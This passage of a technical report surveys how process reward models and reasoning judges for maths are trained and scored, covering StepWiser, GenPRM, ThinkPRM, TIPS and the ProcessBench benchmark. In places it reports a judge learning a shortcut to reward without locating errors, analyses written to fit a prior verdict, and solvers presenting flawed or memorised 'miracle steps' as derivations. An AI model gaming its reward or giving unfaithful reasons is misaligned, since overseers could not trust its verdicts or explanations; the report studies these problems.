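Training adds two cross-entropy losses. One compares v_t with the human label for each labelled step, and the other compares the last value, v_T, with the final-answer label. Since v_T depends on every earlier break and repair, the second loss also adjusts the predictions for unlabelled steps.

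The group trained Qwen3-4B on 20% of PRM800K, with three answer-labelled solutions for every step-labelled one. The resulting model scored 65.8 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.6 for a standard PRM trained on step labels alone. Adding the final-answer loss to the standard PRM raised its score to 61.5, so the extra data and the new structure each account for roughly half of the gain. Without repairs, the new method scored 64.5.

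Two further results show limits to what final answers can contribute. Raising the ratio of final answers to step-labelled solutions from 1:1 to 9:1 barely changed the ProcessBench score, though it helped in other uses. The trained model also links steps only weakly. The effect of v_{t−1} on v_t is 1 − b_t − r_t, which had a median of 0.09, so the final answer has little influence on steps far from the end. Even so, completely blocking its influence on earlier steps lowered the score by four points.

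More human labels could also improve on the supervised baseline of 56.6. Jia and colleagues trained a Qwen3-4B with step supervision on 30,000 balanced PRM800K solutions. It scored about as well as their model that reached 64.3, which is within two points of the September method.

### Cost against accuracy

The table compares each 2026 result with the closest supervised PRM. Only the last three rows compare PRMs built on the same base model, and only the last two come from a single study.

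| Method | Labels from people | Other information | ProcessBench | Closest supervised result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-aware learning | None | Final answers, rollouts and a model that reads them | 57.4 | 56.5 |
| Unsupervised PRM | None | None | About 48 | 56.5 |
| Bag of prefixes, final answers | None | Final answers | 40.2 | 56.5 |
| Bag of prefixes, PRM800K | One per solution, derived from step labels | None | 64.3 | Nearly the same |
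| Reasoning State Propagation | 20% of PRM800K | Final answers | 65.8 | 56.6 |

The noise-aware method needs no annotators, but it requires about 8 million completions, eight rollouts for each of a million steps. The bag-of-prefixes method needs only a check of each final answer, but it scores lower. Unsupervised training took about 5.5 hours on eight H200 GPUs, compared with 4.25 hours for the supervised version, so it is a low-compute option where people or answer keys are scarce. Consensus filtering needs both rollouts and a reading model, and it discards half or more of the data, but it produced the strongest PRM in the Qwen comparison.

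Producing proof-checker labels requires a model that can write both prose and formal code, and the supply of these labels should grow as such models improve. For proofs, judges trained on them are already better than judges trained on PRM800K. Human labels remain the better choice for ordinary solutions when labelled examples are limited, and a small set of them adds information that final answers lack. The September method scored 9.6 points lower on ProcessBench when it was trained without any human step labels.

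The source of the labels may matter less than whether the judge reasons before it answers. The untrained Qwen3-4B in the *LeanPRM* comparison scored 74.3 on ProcessBench by writing out its reasoning first. The June and September methods trained the same 4B model to return scores directly, and their results were about nine points lower. Training the reasoning judge on human labels raised its score to 83.0, so good labels still helped, but it has to write an analysis of every solution it judges.

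## How the judge is trained and how it gives a verdict

The same labelled steps can train a judge that returns only a score or one that writes out a check of the step before deciding. Since 2025, judges that write out a check first have scored higher on ProcessBench, but they use far more computation per verdict.

### Classifiers: one score per step

At each token, a language model computes a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the text so far. Its last layer turns that state into a probability for every possible next token. To build a classifier PRM, researchers usually replace the last layer with a scoring head, a small layer that outputs one number between 0 and 1, and read its output at the end of each step. They can also keep the last layer and train the model to write "+" or "−" after each step, using the probability of "+" as the score. Xiong and colleagues trained their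 classifiers this second way, as a conversation in which each message contains one step and each reply is "+" or "−".

Both designs use the cross-entropy loss, which grows as the score moves away from the label, so training corrects confident mistakes most strongly. For example, the false identity in paragraph 2 of the cosine solution has the label 0, so a score of 0.05 gives a loss of 0.05, a score of 0.40 gives 0.51, and a score of 0.98 gives 3.9.

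If s_t is the score of step t, a threshold θ turns the scores into a first-error index:

first error = the smallest t with s_t < θ, or −1 if no score is below θ.

With the invented scores for the cosine solution (0.98, 0.96, 0.05, 0.40 and 0.10), a threshold of 0.5 correctly placed the error in paragraph 2. A threshold of 0.97 would place it in paragraph 1, and a threshold of 0.03 would find no error.

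Real scores rarely leave such a wide gap, so a higher threshold catches more errors but also rejects more sound steps. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) plots this trade-off over a range of thresholds and reports that its training method, PRISM, achieves a better balance than a baseline classifier.

For a classifier trained on yes-or-no labels, 0.5 is the natural threshold. Other reward models' scores have no natural midpoint, so researchers often choose the threshold using part of the test itself. Jia and colleagues used the MATH part of ProcessBench, while *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) used the GSM8K part and applied the threshold to the change in score from one step to the next. This gives the model an advantage on the part used for tuning.

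Classifiers take little compute to run, because one reading of the text yields a score for every step and the model writes nothing except, in some versions, the signs. A language model processes text from left to right, so each score depends only on the text up to that point, and a classifier can also judge a solution that is still being written. However, it gives no reasons for its scores and can't use more compute on a hard step.

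### Critics: one index for the whole solution

A critic model reads the whole solution before it answers, so it can use later paragraphs to find an earlier mistake. It usually checks the paragraphs one by one in writing before it gives a verdict. For a solution with n numbered paragraphs, it returns an index from 0 to n − 1, or −1 if it finds no error.

That writing accounts for much of the computation. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimates computation as twice the number of parameters times the number of tokens. By this measure, Qwen3-8B used about 17 trillion operations per ProcessBench solution, which corresponds to roughly 1,000 tokens.

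Critics need no labels, but they are less dependable than trained judges. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues found in *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) that changing a few words of the prompt could move a critic's score by three or four points. Many outputs contained no usable verdict, because the model solved the problem from scratch, repeated itself or ran out of tokens. When the critic was a 14B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, its accurate analyses were mostly shorter than 3,000 tokens, while many inaccurate ones ran to 7,000 or 8,000.

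General models can also be too lenient. In the results that *GPRM* (2026) lists for OlympiadBench, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct accepted 94.1% of the correct solutions but located only 31.0% of the errors. Stricter instructions help somewhat. Zhou and colleagues raised Qwen3-8B's average ProcessBench score from 65.9 to 69.9 by prompting it to be more critical, but found that such prompts didn't transfer well to other benchmarks.

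### StepWiser: an analysis and a verdict for each chunk

StepWiser, the judge that Xiong and colleagues built, is trained on step labels and is given only the prefix, like a classifier, but it also writes an analysis, as a critic does. It is prompted to decide whether one new chunk contains any explicit errors. It states the purpose of the chunk, checks its logic and calculations against the problem and the earlier chunks, and ends with "Positive" or "Negative" in a box.

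In one test problem, Alice plays a game with 60 boxes of pebbles and loses if any box becomes empty. One chunk of the solution includes the claim that Alice must keep the totals of two groups of boxes within one pebble of each other to survive. According to StepWiser's analysis, this is not necessarily true, because the rules require only that each box keep at least one pebble.

In training, StepWiser earns a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the chunk's label and 0 if it doesn't. The reward doesn't quite match the prompt, which is about errors, because the labels depend on how often the solver succeeds in rollouts after the chunk.

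The training algorithm is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. For each chunk, the judge writes four responses, and GRPO compares their rewards. The advantage of response i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the four rewards) / (their standard deviation).

GRPO then makes every token of a response more likely if the response's advantage is positive and less likely if the advantage is negative. If three verdicts are right and one is wrong, each right response has an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one has −1.73. The analysis gets no separate grade, so its wording becomes more or less likely along with the verdict.

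If all four verdicts on a chunk agree, every advantage is 0 and the judge learns nothing from that chunk. For example, a judge that gives the same verdict 95% of the time will produce four identical verdicts on 81% of chunks. Identical verdicts were common in early runs, especially with the 7B model, whose responses soon became too uniform. Training stalled after about 200 steps.

To fix this, Xiong's group changed GRPO's clipping, which limits how far an update can move a token's probability. The limit is normally the same in both directions, but the group allowed increases of up to 28% and decreases of up to 20%. A token with a probability of 0.10 can then rise to 0.128 in one update instead of 0.12. This lets unlikely wordings and verdicts become more probable faster, but it makes no difference to a token at 0.90, which the 20% limit already allowed to reach 1. The group trained the judge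 this way for 800 steps. Training took about five days on eight A100 GPUs, just over a third of the time spent labelling the chunks.

The group also trained StepWiser on balanced data, with as many bad chunks as good ones.

### How much StepWiser gains, and from what

The table gives average ProcessBench scores for 7B judges trained on each type of rollout label. Scores in the last column are based on a majority vote over eight verdicts.

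| Rollout labels | Classifier | StepWiser | StepWiser, eight votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 38.9 | 53.8 | 55.8 |
| Ratio | 35.7 | 60.5 | 61.8 |
| Effective reward | 39.7 | 61.9 | 64.1 |

StepWiser beat the classifier by 15 to 25 points. The paper's breakdown by subset implies classifier averages one to three points higher than those used here, but StepWiser would still be ahead. The relative labels (ratio and effective reward) were clearly better than absolute ones for StepWiser, but made no consistent difference to the classifiers. A judge may need to be fairly capable to benefit from better labels.

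Unlike the classifiers, StepWiser writes an analysis and is trained with reinforcement learning. To separate the effects of these two differences, Xiong and colleagues removed one component at a time, using ratio labels.

| Version | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised classifier | 24.1 | 35.7 |
| Analysis, supervised training on filtered examples | 23.1 | Not reported |
| Reinforcement learning, no analysis | 34.3 | 47.9 |
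| Reinforcement learning and analysis, unbalanced data | Not reported | 47.9 |
| Full StepWiser | 36.2 | 60.5 |

Reinforcement learning accounts for most of the gain in the 1.5B model. The written analysis added only 1.9 points there, but 12.6 points in the 7B model. The group attributes this difference to the analysis drawing on the model's own reasoning ability, so a stronger model benefits more.

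The supervised version that writes an analysis was trained on a fixed set of examples whose verdicts matched the labels. It did slightly worse than the classifier, and its training loss soon stopped falling. Xiong's group concluded that fixed examples can't teach this kind of judging well, and that the judge has to keep learning from its own new attempts.

### Two equal falls with different causes

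Removing the analysis lowered the 7B judge's score from 60.5 to 47.9, and removing the balancing lowered it by the same amount. These judges fail in different ways, which can't be seen from the score because it is the harmonic mean of two accuracies. The next table shows the two separately, one for solutions with an error, where the judge must name the right step, and one for fully correct solutions. The averages cover all four parts of ProcessBench.

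| 7B judge | GSM8K, with error | GSM8K, correct | Average, with error | Average, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full StepWiser | 66.5% | 80.0% | 58.9% | 62.8% |
| No analysis | 45.5% | 82.5% | 39.8% | 61.8% |
| No balancing | 42.5% | 95.5% | 35.8% | 72.8% |

When the judge answers without the analysis, Xiong and colleagues describe a decline on both kinds of solution, but in their figures accuracy drops by 19 points on solutions with errors and barely changes on correct ones. Finding an error often requires redoing the calculation, and a judge that must answer at once has no space to do that.

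Without balancing, the judge is biased towards "Positive", accepting 95.5% of the correct GSM8K solutions but locating only 42.5% of the errors. A small imbalance may be enough to cause this. At the smaller model's setting, only 56.5% of the ratio labels were good, though the paper doesn't give the share for the 7B model. According to Xiong's group, online training amplifies the bias and can eventually make training collapse.

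This kind of bias should be easier to correct. Making the unbalanced judge stricter would help it find more errors, though it would lose some of its extra accuracy on correct solutions. The judge without an analysis doesn't have that extra accuracy to give up.

### GenPRM and ThinkPRM: learning from another model's analyses

Two judges from April 2025 also write an analysis before giving a verdict, but they learned from analyses that a larger model had written. *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added program checks to the analysis. Khalifa and colleagues aimed to train their judge, ThinkPRM, with as few labels as possible.

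| | StepWiser | GenPRM | ThinkPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Problem, earlier chunks and one new chunk | Problem, steps so far, and its own earlier analyses and program results | Problem and all the steps to be judged |
| Output | An analysis and one verdict | An analysis, a program and one verdict | One long analysis with a verdict on every step |
| Step labels | Rollouts | Rollouts, cross-checked by QwQ-32B | People (PRM800K) |
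| Example analyses | None | From QwQ-32B | From QwQ-32B-Preview |
| Training | Reinforcement learning | Supervised, 23,000 examples | Supervised, 1,000 examples |

GenPRM writes an analysis of each step and then a short program to check it. The program runs, and its output goes back into the judge's input before the verdict. The score is the probability the judge gives to the word "Yes" at the verdict, with a threshold of 0.5.

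To make the training data, Zhao and colleagues sampled solutions to 7,500 MATH problems and ran 32 to 128 rollouts per step, using the most rollouts for the hardest problems. They labelled a step good if the success rate after it was at least 0.8 times the rate before it, much like StepWiser's ratio rule. QwQ-32B then wrote the analyses and programs and gave its own verdicts. If any verdict disagreed with the rollout label, the researchers discarded the whole solution, which removed about 51% of the data.

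The 7B GenPRM scored 75.2 on ProcessBench. A version trained on the same data to answer "Yes" or "No" immediately scored 60.0, so writing before giving a verdict added about 15 points. Most of the gain came from the written analysis. With eight votes, a judge trained only to write analyses scored 78.8, one trained only to write and run programs scored 69.6, and the full GenPRM, which does both, scored 80.5.

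Relative labels helped GenPRM less than they helped StepWiser. GenPRM scored 73.2 with absolute labels and 75.2 with relative labels based on a ratio, a gain of two points, while StepWiser gained nearly seven. One likely reason is that QwQ-32B's cross-check had already removed many of GenPRM's bad labels. The threshold mattered about as much as the type of label, since GenPRM's score fell to 72.3 when any drop in the success rate made a step count as wrong.

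For ThinkPRM, Khalifa and colleagues had QwQ-32B-Preview check solutions from PRM800K. As training data, they kept 1,000 analyses that followed the required format, stayed under a length limit and agreed with the human label on every step. These contain about 8,000 step labels, roughly 1% of the 712,000 they used to train a classifier from the same base model. The 14B ThinkPRM beat that classifier by up to eight points on the two hardest parts of ProcessBench. Fine-tuning QwQ-32B-Preview on the 1,000 analyses took only 4.5 hours on one A100.

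The figure of 1% leaves out what the larger model contributed. The human labels were used only to choose which analyses to keep, while the method of checking a step came from QwQ-32B-Preview, which scores 71.5 as an untrained critic in the results listed in *GPRM*. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) later reported a comparison in which the 14B ThinkPRM averaged 59.1 across all of ProcessBench. Much of the benefit of fine-tuning may also have come from cleaner output. Fine-tuning sharply reduced endless or unusable responses for most models, and the 1.5B version gained more than 70 points.

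The human labels still helped. When Khalifa's group filtered analyses only by whether the last verdict matched the correctness of the final answer, they got nearly twice as many examples, but the judge trained on them was clearly worse at guiding a solver. Presumably, some of those analyses reached the right overall verdict with wrong verdicts on the steps, and the judge learned to imitate them.

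ThinkPRM writes all its verdicts in one text, so an early verdict can influence later ones. After it calls one step wrong, it is more likely to reject the next ones. Its scores can also cluster near 0 and 1, partly because they are the probabilities of single words, so they represent uncertainty poorly.

GenPRM and ThinkPRM learned from fixed, filtered examples, the approach that failed for the 1.5B StepWiser. Their examples were better, written by a 32B reasoning model, and most of these judges started from models already distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Fixed examples therefore seem to work when a stronger model writes them. StepWiser doesn't need a stronger model to write its analyses, which may partly explain its lower scores, although the judges also started from different base models.

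### Voting over verdicts

A generative judge can check a step several times and combine the verdicts, whereas a classifier gives the same score every time. Taking eight votes raised the 7B StepWiser's score by 1.3 to 2.2 points. Xiong and colleagues think the gain is small because each verdict has only two possible values, so voting has less noise to remove than it does with many different final answers.

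GenPRM's results cast doubt on this explanation. Its verdicts are also binary, but averaging the "Yes" probabilities from eight analyses raised the 7B score by 5.3 points, from 75.2 to 80.5. The 1.5B version gained 6.1 points and the 32B version 5.0. StepWiser's gain may instead have been small because reinforcement learning had made its responses too similar, since voting helps most when the responses contain different mistakes.

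Voting can't remove a bias that most of the votes share. On Hard2Verify, the test made from Olympiad problems, Zhou and colleagues took eight votes from Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode. Accuracy on correct solutions rose from 78.6% to 92.1%, but accuracy on erroneous ones rose only from 18.0% to 18.8%, because most of the individual analyses had missed the error.

For difficult proofs, *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) replaces the majority vote with a unanimity rule, so a proof passes only if all eight checks accept it. Suppose each check has an independent 30% chance of finding a subtle flaw. At least five of the eight would find it only 6% of the time, but at least one would find it 94% of the time. Unanimity also rejects more sound proofs. If each check independently rejects 5% of them, only 66% pass all eight.

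### Rewarding only the overall verdict

The highest-scoring of the recent trained generative judges is trained without step labels or another model's analyses. It uses TIPS, a method Fan and colleagues published in September 2026. The judge reads a whole solution, writes an analysis, labels every step and then says whether the solution is correct. The reward is 1 if this final verdict is right and 0 otherwise, whether or not the judge's step labels are right.

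Training with TIPS on 3,200 solutions raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2. In the same comparison, GPT-5.4-Instruct scored 79.4 and Claude-4.7-Opus scored 79.3 without training as critics. The older reasoning model o1-mini scored higher than the TIPS-trained model, at 87.9. *LeanPRM*'s 4B judge, trained on human step labels, had reached 83.0.

Fan's group explains the improvement with a result from information theory. Let D be the true verdict on the solution, Y the true step labels, R what the model has computed from reading the solution, and Z the analysis it then writes. If P_e is the error rate of the overall verdict, then

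I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R).

The left side is how much information about the step labels the analysis adds. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the overall verdict before the model writes anything. The formula subtracts the uncertainty that corresponds to the judge's error rate and any uncertainty about the verdict that would remain if all the step labels were known. With invented values of 0.8 bits for the first term, an error rate of 10% (0.47 bits) and 0.1 bits for the last term, the analysis must add at least 0.23 bits of information about the step labels.

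If reading alone doesn't settle the verdict, and the verdict depends on the steps, an accurate judge has to examine the steps in its analysis. The step labels written afterwards could still be wrong.

Fan and colleagues found that training helped the judge more when it wrote an analysis than when it output only labels. One round of training raised the ProcessBench score of the Instruct version of the same 4B model by 13.9 points with an analysis and by 0.7 points with labels alone.

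The method can also fail in the way the formula suggests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's overall verdicts improved quickly, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. The model had apparently learned a shortcut for recognising wrong solutions without locating their errors. The counterpart model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved on both measures.

Xiong and colleagues argued that rewards for each step are critical, citing StepWiser's score of 61.9 against 43.9 for RL-TANGO, a judge rewarded only for its overall verdict. But RL-TANGO started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same model that took the shortcut in the TIPS experiment. Step rewards may be necessary when starting from a model of that kind, but TIPS shows that a model already trained to reason at length can do without them.

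### Whether the written analysis decides the verdict

Training usually checks only the judge's verdicts, not the written analysis that appears to explain them. A judge could therefore settle on a verdict first and then write an analysis to fit it. People who read the analysis would then learn little about why the judge accepted or rejected a step.

In one example from Xiong and colleagues, StepWiser reaches the right verdict with a faulty analysis. A word problem says that Cindy's maths and science books weigh 2 pounds each. The earlier steps assume that she has two of each, and the new chunk adds only that her English book weighs 3 pounds. StepWiser correctly accepts the chunk, since the problem gives that weight. But its analysis also lists the two maths books and two science books as facts from the problem, which never gives those numbers. The reward would be 1 with or without this mistake.

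Zhou and colleagues looked for the judge's verdict on a step in its hidden state, before it wrote the paragraph about that step. They had the judge analyse each of a set of flawed solutions 16 times and kept the solutions whose error it sometimes found and sometimes missed. They recorded the hidden state at the blank line just before the paragraph about the wrong step, and averaged it separately for the analyses that found the error and those that missed it. The difference between the two averages is a direction in the hidden-state space that corresponds to strictness.

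At the best setting, adding this direction at the blank lines made Qwen3-8B accept a third fewer flawed solutions on the MATH part of ProcessBench. A similar direction for leniency reduced wrongful rejections by 56.5%. The judge's inclination to accept or reject a step is therefore at least partly present before it writes about that step.

The analysis can still involve real checking. In one case, the judge had accepted a solution that simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44. After the change, it worked through the arithmetic and got the correct result, x + 59. The earlier state seems to influence both how carefully the judge checks and what it concludes. By that point, the judge has also read the whole solution and written about the previous steps, so an early inclination may itself come from reasoning.

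Judges score much lower when they skip the analysis, so writing it improves their verdicts. This doesn't prove that the stated reasons are the real ones, because writing also gives the model more computation before it answers. GenPRM does show that some verdicts depend on the output of the programs a judge writes. Its version trained only on programs scored 64.2 when it wrote programs without running them and 69.6 when it saw their output, with nothing else changed.

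Evidence from outside maths suggests that rewarding verdicts alone makes a judge's reasons worse. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied models that choose the better of two responses, and measured what share of human experts' reasons each model also gave. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose about equally well, but o3-mini's share was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models gave only about 40% of the experts' reasons. Training on verdicts alone lowered the share, while a reward that also required matching reasons raised it from 25% to 37% and made the choices more accurate. Most of these judgements were about writing, code and general conversation, where several reasons can be valid, so the figures may not apply to judging a false step in a calculation.

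Some newer methods therefore grade the analysis as well as the verdict. *Judging the Justification* (2026) trains on pairs of judgements, always ranking a correct verdict above an incorrect one and ranking judgements with the same outcome by the quality of their argument. For proofs, *AdvancedMathBench* uses another model to score each analysis by how well it agrees with an expert's assessment. This scoring makes it harder for a judge to earn a reward with a lucky verdict, but it requires expert assessments, and the scoring model can make mistakes.

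## How ProcessBench is built and scored

Most comparisons of judges so far in this report use ProcessBench, which grades a judge's verdict but not the analysis behind it. Zheng and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, released it in December 2024 and presented it at the ACL conference in July 2025. They compared it with three earlier tests, of which only PRM800K had step labels from people. By their count, PRM800K's test data contained only 90 usable solutions, because the later solutions all stopped at the first error. Another of the three, MathCheck-GSM, had 516 solutions, but their errors were artificial.

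### Problems, solutions and steps

The problems come from the test sets of GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, generated the solutions. None was a reasoning model, so the solutions are short by current standards. Zheng's group left four weaker models out of the two hardest subsets, and a bug in the group's code kept two of the strongest out of the MATH subset.

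Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compared each final answer with the reference answer. The researchers then chose 200 solutions with right answers and 200 with wrong answers for GSM8K, and 500 of each for every other subset. They spread the selection across models so that neither the weakest nor the strongest dominated.

The models that wrote the solutions used blank lines inconsistently. Some left one after almost every sentence, while others packed several inferences into a long paragraph. The researchers removed all the line breaks and asked Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to insert blank lines without changing the text. In one solution about the foci of an ellipse, the original layout separated formulas from the sentences that introduced them. The new version has four paragraphs, each with a complete piece of reasoning. Qwen altered the content of fewer than 0.5% of solutions, and the researchers dropped any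 whose final answer had changed.

### Three matching verdicts from up to five experts

The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had passed an exam and a tutorial, but they hesitated over competition problems they were unsure how to solve. The researchers therefore gave them the reference solutions and answers, but told them to check every step of the model's solution.

Three experts independently looked for the earliest error in each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined until three agreed. ProcessBench leaves out solutions on which no three experts agreed, such as those with a 2–2–1 split. It also leaves out the few solutions, under 1%, that had a wrong final answer but no error the experts could find, some of which probably had a faulty reference answer. In all, it leaves out about 30% of the solutions.

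| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions with an error | 207 | 594 | 661 | 759 |
| Fully correct solutions | 193 | 406 | 339 | 241 |
| Average steps, with an error | 5.3 | 6.8 | 8.9 | 8.6 |
| Average steps, correct | 5.1 | 6.0 | 8.7 | 7.4 |
| First three experts agreed, with an error | 66.7% | 59.4% | 52.8% | 47.8% |
| First three experts agreed, correct | 95.9% | 91.9% | 85.0% | 80.1% |
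| Right answers with an error | 3.5% | 18.8% | 32.2% | 51.8% |

The experts agreed much more often on correct solutions than on erroneous ones, where they had to choose the same step as well as agree that there was an error. For 26.6% of the erroneous Omni-MATH solutions, it took five experts to get three matching verdicts.

These rates cover only the solutions that the group kept. Across all four subsets, the first three experts agreed on 66% of them. If the group discarded 30% of the solutions the experts read, the first three agreed on only about 46% of the original pool. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some labels may still be wrong, especially on Olympiad problems, and that the discarded solutions may include the most difficult ones.

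In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), six physicists also had trouble agreeing on the first false step in 18 solutions to hard physics questions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step, or 64% if neighbouring steps counted as a match. ProcessBench requires three matching verdicts, which removes many such ambiguous cases and makes the labels more reliable but the test less representative. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of logical and scientific reasoning, required only two matching verdicts out of three and discarded about 15%.

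Many of the errors in ProcessBench come in the first few steps, mostly steps 0–3 for GSM8K and MATH and steps 1–5 for the two harder subsets, but these steps can cover much of a solution. A typical erroneous GSM8K solution has five steps, so steps 0–3 are all but the last. In a nine-step OlympiadBench solution, steps 1–5 extend past the middle. Pandit and colleagues describe the errors in Hard2Verify as falling mid-solution, after a few steps, which may be much the same pattern.

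### Right answers with wrong steps

The experts found an error in 521 of the 1,700 solutions with right answers, or 31%. The share rises steeply with difficulty, from 3.5% on GSM8K (7 of 200) to 52% on Omni-MATH (259 of 500). Zheng's group saw the same trend in each model that wrote solutions, and none stood out as much worse than the others.

Checking only the answer therefore tests the working well on grade-school problems but poorly on hard competition problems. On Omni-MATH, slightly more than half of the solutions with right answers were flawed. An answer check would pass all 521 flawed solutions with right answers, and a training method that rewards right answers would reinforce them as strongly as the sound ones.

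Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, classified the ways faulty reasoning can still reach the right answer. They found 131 instances of six kinds in solutions from a 4B model trained only on final answers. The most common was using an operation without checking its conditions, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0, when x happens to be 2. In other cases the error didn't affect the answer, as when a solution finds x = −5 instead of 5 but the question asks for |x|. There were also numerical coincidences, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4.

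The "miracle steps" of the title are sudden jumps to a correct result that nothing before them supports. To find out where they came from, the researchers made the model answer without working and collected its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 83% of problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of problems with other flaws. Mang's group considers memorised answers a likely cause, since a model that already has the answer can write it down at the end of a failed derivation.

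ProcessBench's solutions date from 2024, and newer models still produce flawed solutions with right answers, but estimates of how many vary widely:

- Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, had mathematics graduate students mark solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B to 146 competition problems. Of the 117 with right answers, only 49.6% had sound reasoning. All 13 right answers to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad had flawed working.
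- Mang and colleagues gave stronger models 32 questions that the 4B model had never solved soundly, although it had sometimes reached the right answer. GPT-5 got 29 right, 4 of them by flawed reasoning. For o4-mini, the figures were 25 and 12.
- *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) found very low scores for reasoning in 66 of 996 right-answer solutions, or 6.6%.
- Yeadon and colleagues found an error in 24 of 154 right-answer solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, or 16%. In only two of them did the error undermine the argument for the answer. In the others, the model had repaired the mistake or left it in an abandoned attempt, or the mistake concerned a side remark or a calculation that did not affect the result.

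Different marking standards account for some of this spread. Guo's group counts a conclusion drawn from a few examples as a flaw, even if the conclusion is true, while Yeadon's group doesn't count a missing justification as an error if the claim is plausible. ProcessBench's experts could mark missing justifications that affected validity, so its 51.8% figure probably includes some incomplete arguments as well as false statements. The dataset doesn't record the type or seriousness of an error, so separating the two would require marking the solutions again.

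### From an index to a score

Like the experts, a judge has to give the index of the earliest error, or −1 if there is none, but it doesn't see the reference solution. In one GSM8K item, which EvalScope prints as a sample, neighbours put 18 pink plastic flamingos on a lawn. They take a third of them away, paint those white and put them back, then add 18 more pink ones. In paragraph 1, the solution being judged counts 18 pink flamingos after the painting instead of 12. The label is therefore 1, and a judge that returns −1 or any other index is wrong.

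The score combines two accuracies:

A_err = share of erroneous solutions for which the judge returns the labelled index

A_cor = share of correct solutions for which the judge returns −1

ProcessBench score = 2 × A_err × A_cor / (A_err + A_cor)

ProcessBench's F1 score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on solutions with errors and its accuracy on correct solutions, so it stays close to the lower of the two when they differ. Each of the four subsets gets its own F1 score, and the overall score is their plain average. GSM8K has only 400 solutions and the other subsets have 1,000 each, so each GSM8K solution counts for more in the overall score.

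In the results of Zheng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct accepted all 193 correct GSM8K solutions but located only 16 of the 207 errors. Its accuracies are 100% and 7.7%, so

score = 2 × 1 × 0.077 / (1 + 0.077) = 0.143,

or 14.3 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. The judge gave the right output for 209 of 400 solutions, so plain accuracy would have put it at 52%, although it almost never found a mistake.

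Papers call this score F1, but the usual F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For the task of recognising correct solutions, recall is the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts, and precision is the share of accepted solutions that are correct. On GSM8K, a judge that accepts every solution has a recall of 100% and a precision of 193/400, or 48%, which gives a usual F1 of 65. Its ProcessBench score is 0 because it never locates an error. A judge that rejects every solution also scores 0, even if it locates every error correctly.

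The ProcessBench score also depends less than the usual F1 on the proportions of erroneous and correct solutions. Adding more erroneous solutions of the same kind would lower the precision, and therefore the usual F1, of the judge that accepts everything, but would not change its A_err or A_cor. Guo's group reports the usual F1 for detecting flawed solutions, which doesn't measure whether a judge finds the erroneous step, so those figures aren't comparable with ProcessBench scores.

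On seven-step solutions, a judge that picks at random from the eight possible outputs is right one time in eight on both groups, so it scores 12.5. Some weak judges score lower because they reject nearly every correct solution.

Giving the judge the reference answer would change what the test measures. When Yeadon's group gave it to eight language models, their balanced accuracy (the plain average of the accuracies on flawed and sound solutions) rose from 0.64 to 0.80. To score well on that measure, a model only has to notice that a solution contains an error, not locate it. The share of errors that the models located exactly rose less, from 26% to 38%. The models showed no evident improvement on solutions with a right answer and a wrong step, since comparing answers can't expose such errors.

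### Thresholds for judges that return numbers

Two PRMs from the company Skywork return scores with no natural midpoint, so Zheng's group had to choose a threshold for them. The group picked the threshold that gave the best score on the GSM8K subset and used it for all four subsets.

A threshold chosen on GSM8K, where solutions are short and easy, may not be the best one for Olympiad problems, so the researchers also found the best threshold for each subset separately. This raised the smaller Skywork model's score on Omni-MATH from 19.2 to 22.6 and the larger one's score on OlympiadBench from 22.9 to 27.1. Gan and colleagues avoid tuning on the test data by using a fixed threshold of 0.5.

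For the smaller Skywork model on Omni-MATH, the better threshold raised accuracy on correct solutions from 32.8% to 58.5%. The threshold must have been more lenient, since the model accepted more of these solutions. Accuracy at locating errors also rose slightly, from 13.6% to 14.0%. A more lenient threshold can help locate errors by reducing false alarms, because a judge that wrongly rejects step 1 gets no credit for an error in step 4, even if it would have recognised that error.

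### How step errors compound

A simple model shows how much false alarms lower a judge's score. Let ε be the probability that the judge rejects a sound step, and let c be its catch rate, the probability that it rejects the step with the first error. Assume that both are the same for every step and that the verdicts are independent.

To accept a correct solution with n steps, the judge must accept each step in turn. It accepts one with probability 1 − ε, so it accepts all of them with probability

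(1 − ε)^n.

With a false-alarm rate of ε = 5%, a judge would accept 0.95^8, or about 66%, of correct solutions with n = 8 steps. To accept 90% of them, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 1.3%.

To locate an error that follows k sound steps, the judge must accept those k steps and then reject the next one. The probability is

(1 − ε)^k × c.

Steps after the error don't matter, because the judge has already given its answer. In the cosine solution, two sound paragraphs come before the false identity. With ε = 5% and c = 80%, the judge locates the error with probability 0.95² × 0.8, or 72%. With five sound paragraphs before the error, the probability would be 62%.

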